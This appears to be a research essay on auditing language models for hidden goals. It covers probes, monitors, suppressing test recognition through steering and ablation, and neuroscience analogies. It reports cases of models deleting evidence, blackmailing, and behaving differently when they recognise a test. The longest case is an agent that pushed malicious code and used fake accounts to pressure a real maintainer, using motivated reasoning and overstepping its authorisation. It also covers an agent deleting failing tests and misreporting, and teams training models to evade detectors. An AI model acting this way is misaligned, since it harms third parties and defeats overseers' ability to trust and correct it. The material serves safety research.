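The case for probes is stronger when they monitor a model at work. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one, then tested how well monitors flagged the steps from the start of the harmful task onwards. For the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. The probe also took far less compute to run. But the agents were explicitly told to carry out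 the secret task, so this does not show that a probe would detect a goal a model developed by itself.

### Goals that nobody planted

Nearly all the models in these tests received their hidden goals from short, targeted training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make these goals easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. But planted goals can also be harder to detect if the model has learned to deny having a goal that it doesn't believe it has.

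A better test would use behaviour that emerged without anyone intending it, such as cheating on tasks to earn a higher reward. Researchers would fix the detectors and their thresholds in advance, then run them on copies of a model saved at many stages of its ordinary training. A second team, without access to the detectors' results, would identify the copies that had developed the behaviour. The detectors would have to outperform both simple questioning and a monitor that reads only text, and they would have to not flag copies without the behaviour.

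The second team should rely on actions where possible. Smith and colleagues note that the clearest evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what someone says they believe, and that models which only talk rarely provide such evidence. An agent provides some if it deletes a failing test and then reports that the code passed. But the team would still have to vary the situation to check whether the agent was pursuing a goal or repeating a habit that training had rewarded.

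The number of test cases also matters. If a detector caught all of ten independent cases, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). To show that it catches at least 95%, it would have to catch all of 59 cases. Saved copies from a single training run would not count as independent, so the test would need many runs or models from several developers.

Such a test would still miss goals that no other method can find. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because researchers can only label a lie they can already detect in some way. They propose a contest in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and the other tries to catch those models. The first team would know what it had trained the models to do, but it would still have to show that the models believed what they were hiding. The contest would also have to put at least as much pressure on the detectors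 as training the most capable models does. If a detector kept working under those conditions and also found goals that had emerged naturally, auditors would have good reason to trust it on a goal that nobody planted. If it then found nothing, that would establish only that the goal was absent under the conditions the auditor had tried, as the model that promoted Bird Labs shows.

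## What steering and ablation add to an audit of a model's goals

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case its results are weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. Auditors can look for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, but finding them doesn't show that recognition affected the result. To find out whether it did, auditors have to suppress the recognition and run the test again.

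### Suppressing recognition of a test

The best-documented attempt is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports tests of that model. Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself, while apparently unobserved. It never behaved unethically, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did in about 11% of the scenarios. However, in over 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

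To find out whether recognition explained the good behaviour, Anthropic took these steps:

1. It looked for sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training, and chose four. The label of one was "Fake or suspicious content".
2. It added six related features and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts. For example, it subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".
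3. It pushed the activations away from one of these 14 directions at every token. It adjusted the strength by trial and error, so that the push changed behaviour without making the output incoherent.
4. It did the same with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features.
5. It excluded garbled responses and counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. The random features reduced the mentions by less and never led to misbehaviour. Anthropic also tried its directions on two other sets of scenarios:

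| Scenarios | Responses mentioning a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest rate of misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved chances to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic also checked how well the four features from the first step predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, they did only slightly better than chance. An auditor who only read the features, without intervening on them, might have concluded that recognition hardly mattered. The features may have predicted poorly because they were active in nearly all the scenarios, which would leave little variation to predict from. In Parkinson's disease, too, a weak correlation did not rule out a useful target.

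Anthropic reconciled the two results by concluding that the features' rise in activity probably explained part of the model's improvement during training, but that the features seemed to explain little of the difference between one response and the next. The features had become more active during training, and suppressing one of them increased misbehaviour, but they were weak predictors. When Anthropic suppressed the same directions in both versions of the model, the earlier version misbehaved more than the final one, which suggests that later training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

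Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, so none of this shows that the model was behaving well in order to deceive its testers.

### Does the direction mean what its label says?

In one scenario, suppressing a test-related direction led the model to delete incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. Loss of test recognition is one possible explanation. Anthropic offers two others, that the suppression made the model take every action available to it or that it impaired the model's reasoning. In longer audits with 50 prompts, most of the extra misbehaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, and the model did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

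The random features are good evidence that general damage isn't the whole explanation. Suppose seven of the 24 directions had caused misbehaviour. If the 14 test-related directions were no different from the random ones, all seven would be test-related only about 1% of the time. But Anthropic matched the strength of the random features only to that of the other autoencoder features. The directions from pairs of prompts varied in strength, and the natural control for them is a direction from a pair of prompts about something else.

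A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried such controls on GLM-5, an open Chinese model. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the team followed the method Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The test scenario let the model blackmail someone. One control direction came from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, and it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction meant to suppress test recognition. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it and often made the model say it was being evaluated.

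The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect of test recognition. But if a sentence about a bookshelf can also increase misbehaviour, an increase after steering is weak evidence about any particular concept.

Part of the problem may be that two sentences differ in many ways besides the intended one. Suppose the difference between their activations has a relevant part of length 1 and an incidental part of length 2, at right angles to it. The relevant part makes up 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the squared length. Averaging over 50 pairs whose incidental parts are unrelated raises the relevant share to 1/(1 + 4/50), or 93%. But averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If texts about tests also tend to mention rules and good conduct, the direction will include those too. Anthropic considers such mixing possible, though less likely because its prompts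 did not mention good or bad behaviour.

Control directions can also be too similar to the one under test. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that a model behaved worse when steered towards the idea that a program would grade its work. Steering it away from the idea of a human grader did not have this effect, even though the two grader directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. An auditor therefore needs controls at several distances from the concept, such as bookshelves, other kinds of grader and other facts about the model's situation. An auditor who reports the strongest of 14 directions should also compare it with the strongest of 14 controls, because the strongest of many directions can have a large effect by chance.

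The need for such experiments has grown as newer models recognise more tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour so far were "only modest". Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, another model from that month, sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

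### Confirming a suspected goal

Interventions can also test a suspicion raised by a readout. Suppose an autoencoder feature labelled "promotes Bird Labs" is active whenever the model in the previous section recommends that company to enterprise customers. An auditor could ablate the feature and ask for recommendations again. If the model stops favouring Bird Labs but still gives good advice about other products, the feature probably helps produce the preference. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, as with any single ablation.

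Researchers have tested this logic on models they had trained to behave in a particular way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier model trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made it add them less often, as expected if the steering direction represents the difference between evaluation and deployment.

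That model had learned a specific trigger, a fictional evaluation company, whereas an ordinary model has to infer from many small clues that it is being tested. The newer model in the same paper is closer to an ordinary one because it infers from clues in the prompt whether it is being tested. If it concludes that it is, it adds a marker to its answer, but its training suppresses any mention of testing in its written reasoning. Because the marker labels each prompt separately, researchers can check whether a steering direction removes recognition on the prompts where the model recognized a test, not only whether it reduces recognition on average.

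A reliable effect may fit more than one account of a model's goals. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, and measured how often it showed awareness of being tested. Steering with features related to scheming increased this rate, but features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased it by a similar amount. An auditor who had tried only the scheming features could have mistaken sycophancy for scheming.

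To tell a sycophantic model from one that wants to pass its tests in order to be deployed, an auditor would need a situation in which the two should behave differently. For example, the prompt could suggest that the researchers hope to see the model misbehave. A sycophantic model should then misbehave more, while a model that wants to be deployed should still behave well.

The same researchers also fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, and the models became better at detecting signs of a test. This is evidence that increasing sycophancy improves test detection. But training can change many things at once, so a control group of models should be trained for equally long on unrelated text.

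Auditors can also exaggerate the effects of training without doing any more of it. Anthropic did this by combining the scores (logits) that two versions of a model assign to each possible next token:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 doubles the change between them. Suppose a model can begin its reply in only two ways, one of which mentions a test. If the log-odds of mentioning it are −4 in the old model and −2 in the new one, the probability rises from 2% to 12%. With α = 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%, so an auditor can find the tendency with far fewer samples.

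When Anthropic amplified the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier. It also became more blunt, which the auditors had not hypothesized. Amplification can therefore reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, whereas steering requires someone to pick a direction first. But amplification can also turn a harmless tendency into a harmful one that neither version has, so auditors still have to confirm their findings in the unamplified model.

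### Replaying an incident with changed facts

Auditors can also intervene without altering activations, by changing only the text a model receives and checking whether the model acts differently. AISI did this after a serious incident in its own testing in July 2026.

AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

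One explanation was that the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the model writes a summary of its work. They took the summary from just before the attack, added statements, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program generated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

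After about four such edits, the model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and against the rules. Yet it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The edits changed what the model said about the maintainer but had no visible effect on the attacks, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. The explicit prohibition, however, stopped most of the attacks. With 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining attack rate is about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise that the prohibition sometimes failed, which is a serious problem for safety. That it usually worked matters more for the question of cause, because it shows that the model was responding to the summary and that an edit could change its behaviour.

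The experiment does not isolate the effect of each fact, because the team averaged over random selections of edits rather than changing one fact at a time, and added the prohibition to the other 16 edits. Runs with the prohibition alone would show whether the model also needed to know that the maintainer was real. Equally long edits about irrelevant details would show whether heavily altering the summary affects the model regardless of what the edits say.

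The direct questions were a kind of readout that predicted the model's actions badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training the model to behave well may have affected its answers to questions more than its behavior on long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check this. A simpler possibility is that the question made the model consider harm that it otherwise ignored. Auditors could test this by asking the question in the middle of the task and then letting the model continue.

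They also found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its attack, a pattern Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". A replay could test this by changing the rules so that the model could proceed only if the maintainer was real and had agreed to take part. If the model reasons toward whatever lets it continue the task, its errors should then favour the conclusion that the maintainer is real.

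### The same belief can have opposite effects

Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when it misbehaved, whereas recognising a test seems to have restrained misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These may be different beliefs, since a model can think that its surroundings are simulated and its actions harm nobody, or that someone is checking whether it behaves well. A direction calculated from "fictional" and "real" prompts could include both beliefs, so suppressing it might make a model behave worse in one test and better in another.

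Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in at most 1%. But the later models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The team therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

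Steering could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could rerun the same 100 challenges while suppressing the later models' suspicion that they are being tested for alignment, leaving their beliefs about the network unchanged. If attacks remained rare and the controls worked, better training would be the more likely explanation.

Such steering would probably have made little difference for Mythos 5, because the model rarely considered that it was in an alignment test. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of AISI's challenges. The models' scores depended heavily on the situation, and suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested can't make up for a scenario missing from the audit.

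### Distinguishing a hidden tendency from one the auditor created

Ablation changes a model's activations only where a direction is present, whereas steering can change them at every token. Suppose a direction has a strength of 3 at one token and 0 at another. Ablation sets both to 0, so it changes only the first token. Steering that subtracts 5 at every token gives −2 and −5, so the second token ends up further below zero even though there was nothing there to suppress. If steering causes misbehaviour but ablation does not, the misbehaviour may be an artefact of the steering, although compensation elsewhere in the model could also weaken the effect of ablation.

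As a further control, auditors can apply the same steering in situations that the model already treats as real. Suppressing test recognition there should change almost nothing, because there is little to suppress. Suppose steering raises misbehaviour from 0% to 8% in obvious tests. A rise from 0% to 1% in realistic tasks would support the auditors' account, while a rise to 8% there too would suggest that the direction promotes misbehaviour directly. Auditors can also rewrite the prompt to make the test more realistic. If this produces as much misbehaviour as steering does, they can be more confident that the misbehaviour under steering was not a side effect of altering the activations.

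General damage is easier to measure, but the measurements are incomplete. Anthropic left out garbled responses, and the study of sycophancy excluded settings in which more than 10% of the model's code was invalid. A model can write valid code and still have lost some of its ability to think through consequences. The team that steered GLM-5 therefore also tested its mathematics and its use of software tools. Asking the steered model to judge other people's conduct would also be useful in an audit. If it can no longer recognise that deleting evidence is wrong, its own decision to delete some is weak evidence about its goals.

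A model may also detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can detect directions added to their activations, and points out that such changes are harder to hide than clues in a prompt. Steering meant to stop a model from recognizing a test could therefore become a clue that it is being tested. Steering with random directions of equal strength is a partial control, if the auditor checks that the model detects them about as often as the intended direction.

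### Do interventions lead to better verdicts?

An experiment that intervenes on a model can be convincing without making auditors more accurate. Sheshadri and colleagues got mixed results from tools that read or alter activations, but those results do not show how much intervening itself helps.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign auditors to models with and without hidden goals. One group could read activations and talk to the model, and a second could also steer and ablate. A third would have the same tools as the second, but the software would secretly replace each direction the auditor chose with a random one of the same strength. If the third group did as well as the second, any advantage over the first would have come from extra time, extra samples or disturbing the model in any way. Every auditor would give a probability that the model had a hidden goal, before and after any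 intervention, so that confident mistakes counted against them.

Such a study would need about 150 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in correct verdicts from 60% to 75%. Repeated audits of the same model are not independent, so the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained would be too few by themselves.

Researchers could also check whether suppressing test recognition improves forecasts of a model's behaviour after release. Before release, auditors would steer the model to suppress recognition, record how often it misbehaved, and forecast its rate of misbehaviour on specified kinds of real work. They would make a second forecast from the ordinary test results and a third from tests with more realistic prompts. Monitors would then measure the real rate after release. If the steering-based forecast was consistently the closest across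 several models, auditors would have a reason to rely on it even when they could not fully explain what the steering direction represented.

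## How far the record from brains applies to neural networks

Auditors of AI models have borrowed many of their methods from neuroscience. Whether they should also expect the failures neuroscience has had depends on how similar brains and language models are as objects of study. This is a narrower question than whether a language model thinks like a person.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Comparing neural networks to brains is popular in both neuroscience and AI interpretability. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal steps, as a kind of "connectomics" for artificial systems, and reports that neuroscientists have taken it up enthusiastically. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) pairs the decoding of brain activity with probes, sparse coding with sparse autoencoders, and microstimulation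 with ablation, patching and steering.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus more on neuroscience's warnings. They point out that researchers can use signals from much of the visual system to decode what a person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. They also describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. Activity soon returned to normal after researchers briefly silenced one side of the area, but it did not recover in time for the movement when they silenced both. Together, the two silencing results suggest that each side can restore the other's activity, which neither result could show alone.

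Some critics think the comparison is too optimistic. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that neuroscience still can't explain in detail how people make decisions, so we are only assuming that a large model's reasoning consists of steps a person could understand. This is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to auditing one, since an auditor may need to answer only a single question about it. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that comparing brains to the Atari processor is too pessimistic, because neuroscientists have learned more from brains than the processor study would suggest.

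In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools find what they are meant to find. Lindsay proposes testing the tools on artificial networks. If some of the failures in brain research come from the tools, auditors who use the same tools will repeat those failures, no matter how much a model differs from a brain.

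*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaging language models does not reproduce the patterns of language loss seen in patients with brain damage. It attributes the human patterns to the particular way the human brain is organised. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about a brain region has a counterpart in a model, but can still learn from the mistakes researchers made in reaching such findings.

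### What full access to a model solves

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed several advantages that research on artificial neural networks has over neuroscience in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Each advantage removes some of the problems with the evidence from brains but leaves others.

**An auditor can record every unit in a neural network without noise.** Auditors don't have to deal with a BOLD signal that can rise while oxygen consumption falls, or with measurements of single connections that repeat poorly in the same person. They also know the strength and sign of every connection, which researchers had to estimate for the worm. But exact recordings don't show whether a model uses the information in them, just as recordings from LIP didn't show how well monkeys could perform without LIP.

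**The same input can be replayed exactly.** Monkeys learned to cope without LIP over a few hundred trials, so the result depended on when researchers looked. A model's weights stay fixed during an audit. If the auditor also fixes the random choices the model makes when it writes, any difference between two runs must come from what the auditor changed. But a thousand replays of one prompt still count as one observation. Replaying the free-customer prompt any number of times would not have exposed the model that secretly promoted Bird Labs.

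**Interventions are easy to run and reverse.** An auditor can alter components chosen at random and restore them afterwards, whereas strokes follow blood vessels and doctors place electrodes where patients need them. Auditors can also create null models that neuroscientists can't, such as the same network with scrambled weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test with B random versions can give a p-value as low as 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

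Compensation remains a problem, since later layers can make up for an ablated one within a single run. Ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the part's normal role. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that an apparent "language network" may seem important because it contains a few outlier neurons, and setting these to zero harms the model's performance in general. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests varying the size of the ablation and comparing it with ablations elsewhere that make the model equally bad at predicting text. If only the original ablation changes the behaviour of interest, general damage is a less likely explanation.

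Auditors can measure the model they are auditing, so they don't need an equivalent of the normative connectome, which made lesion maps for different conditions look alike and blurred the differences between patients. Other researchers can also check a result on the same units, whereas neuroscientists usually lose access to a neuron soon after recording it.

But a detector still has to learn from examples. If nobody knows whether a model has a hidden goal, there are no confirmed examples of that model concealing one, so the examples have to come from lies that researchers requested or from other models with planted goals. One probe that did well on requested lies was barely better than guessing on hidden behaviours, so a detector may still work poorly even when it measures the model being audited.

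### Looking for the parts of a model

A neurologist can find the fusiform gyrus in almost any patient, but researchers have no agreed atlas of a model's parts. Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, and Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% respond to just one. Researchers can study autoencoder features instead of individual units, but Hu and colleagues note that two autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different features, even when the two sets cover much the same directions overall. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers also don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

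Several teams have borrowed the functional localiser from brain imaging to look for specialised parts of neural networks. To find brain regions involved in thinking about other minds, neuroscientists compare activity while people read stories about false beliefs with activity while they read stories about out-of-date photographs. Both kinds of story involve false information, but only the false-belief stories involve a mistaken person.

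*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 11 language models and five models that also process images, using ten stories of each kind. Ablating the 1% of units that the localiser ranked highest did not reduce performance on tests about other people's beliefs significantly more than ablating random units did. Ablating units chosen by a similar contrast between hard and easy arithmetic reduced performance on those tests more than ablating the units chosen for beliefs.

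*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 items and 20 models and did find a small effect. By the paper's estimates, ablating the units that responded least to the contrast did about three quarters as much harm as ablating the selected units. Ablating the selected units did clearly more harm than this control with only three of the eight localisers.

Han, Andreas and colleagues had much more success in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) by choosing neurons based on their estimated effect on the answer. They used pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two prompts by the slope of the answer's score with respect to that activation. If a neuron's activation changes by 3 and each unit adds 0.1 to the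 score, its estimated effect is 0.3.

They did this for 46 tasks in six models, then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task:

| Neurons chosen for | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss of accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

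Shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the whole pattern. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, but it could not solve the reasoning tasks and showed only a division between language and everything else.

These results suggest that large models have parts somewhat like the brain's networks, and that choosing units by their estimated effects identifies those parts better than choosing them by differences in activity. But the studies also differed in their tasks, the units they examined and how they ablated them. A fair comparison would use both methods to choose units for the same tasks, and ablate them in the same way.

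The activity of a neural network's units can be a good guide to which ones are involved in grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating units that responded to a grammatical rule reduced performance by 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. But the rules with the most consistent responses were not the ones that ablation affected most.

Han and colleagues' method needs pairs of prompts, so an auditor can use it only to test for goals they have already thought of. An auditor who suspected the Bird Labs goal, for example, could write a pair that compares enterprise customers with free ones.

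### Knowing what to predict

Researchers can test a map of the brain's speech areas because they can measure a patient's speech without looking at the brain. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that lesion location alone can predict over 60% of the variance in the severity of long-term language loss. It argues that interpretability lacks an external standard of this kind. That claim is too strong for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer, but fair for deception, where researchers often disagree about which responses count as deceptive.

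Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose researchers mislabel 10% of a test set because they count role-play as deception. A perfect detector will agree with only 90% of the labels, while a detector that makes the same mistake will agree with all of them. Planting a goal in the model only partly solves this, because the model may not believe it has that goal.

Readouts can also stop tracking a behaviour once a model has been optimised against them. The record from brains offers no guidance on this, because patients' brains are not trained to score well on connectivity maps. Auditors therefore need to know whether the developer used the same readout, or a similar one, during training.

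### Are hidden goals more like movement or mood?

Brain maps have been more useful for some abilities than for others. In stroke patients, lesion location predicted problems with vision and movement much better than problems with memory. In depression, the connectivity of the stimulated site explained very little of the variance in improvement. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the depression result concerns response to treatment rather than the effect of damage, but mood also seems hard to map.

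Hidden goals are likely to be hard targets too. Like a mood, a goal can affect many kinds of behaviour yet have no visible effect in most situations, so no single response can show whether a model has it. "Deception" also covers several things, and a probe that works on requested lies can do worse than chance on lies told under pressure. Of the four kinds of task that Han and colleagues studied, social reasoning is probably the closest to deception, and ablating its neurons had the weakest effect on related tasks. For one of their localisers, Tsvilodub and colleagues had models classify remarks as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. The units it found did not have the expected effect, although recognising deceit is a different skill from deceiving.

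However, memory deficits may have been hard to predict from lesion location for reasons that don't apply to models. Few of the strokes damaged the relevant regions, whereas an auditor can ablate any part of a model and repeat the test thousands of times. Language is complex and involves many regions, yet lesion location predicts language deficits well, so deficits in a complex ability aren't always hard to predict. The neurons for physical reasoning were about as unselective as those for social reasoning, which suggests that the weak results aren't specific to social reasoning.

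How far the record from brains applies to neural networks probably depends on what the auditor wants to detect. Whether a model's output contradicts information it has stored is fairly well defined, and probes trained on enough varied data have detected such contradictions well for most of the planted goals in recent tests. A lasting goal that nobody planted is more like a mood, because auditors must infer it from a pattern of behaviour and don't know which situations will bring it out. Until detectors have succeeded on such goals, neuroscience results for vision and movement are a poor reason to trust the detectors.

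### Which failures carry over

| Failure in the brain record | Matching risk in an audit | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The BOLD signal can rise while oxygen consumption falls | Misreading a model's activity because the measurement is indirect | No. Software reads the activations exactly |
| LIP tracked monkeys' choices, but silencing it did little lasting harm | Treating information that a probe can read as information that the model uses | Yes |
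| Lesion maps of unrelated conditions shared the same hubs | Mistaking patterns in the text or the prompts for a hidden goal | Yes, but auditors can build better null models |
| Monkeys and mice learned to manage without a silenced area | Concluding that an ablated part does not matter | Yes, though a model compensates within one run |
| Silencing one area of a songbird's brain disrupted another | Blaming the ablated part for damage elsewhere | Partly. The disruption can happen, but a model with fixed weights does not heal over days |
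| Average maps of healthy people predicted individual patients' deficits poorly | Relying on a detector trained on other models or on requested lies | Partly. The activations come from the right model, but the training examples may not |
| Neurons in mice influenced each other differently at rest and during a task | Missing a goal that appears only in certain situations | Yes |
| A strong correlation in 26 depressed patients was much weaker in 295 | Trusting a detector tested on a handful of planted goals | Yes, until researchers test many independent models |
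| Memory was harder to predict than vision or movement | Assuming that success on simple lies extends to lasting goals | Unclear |
| No equivalent | Trusting a readout that developers have optimised a model against | No. The brain record can't show how large this risk is |
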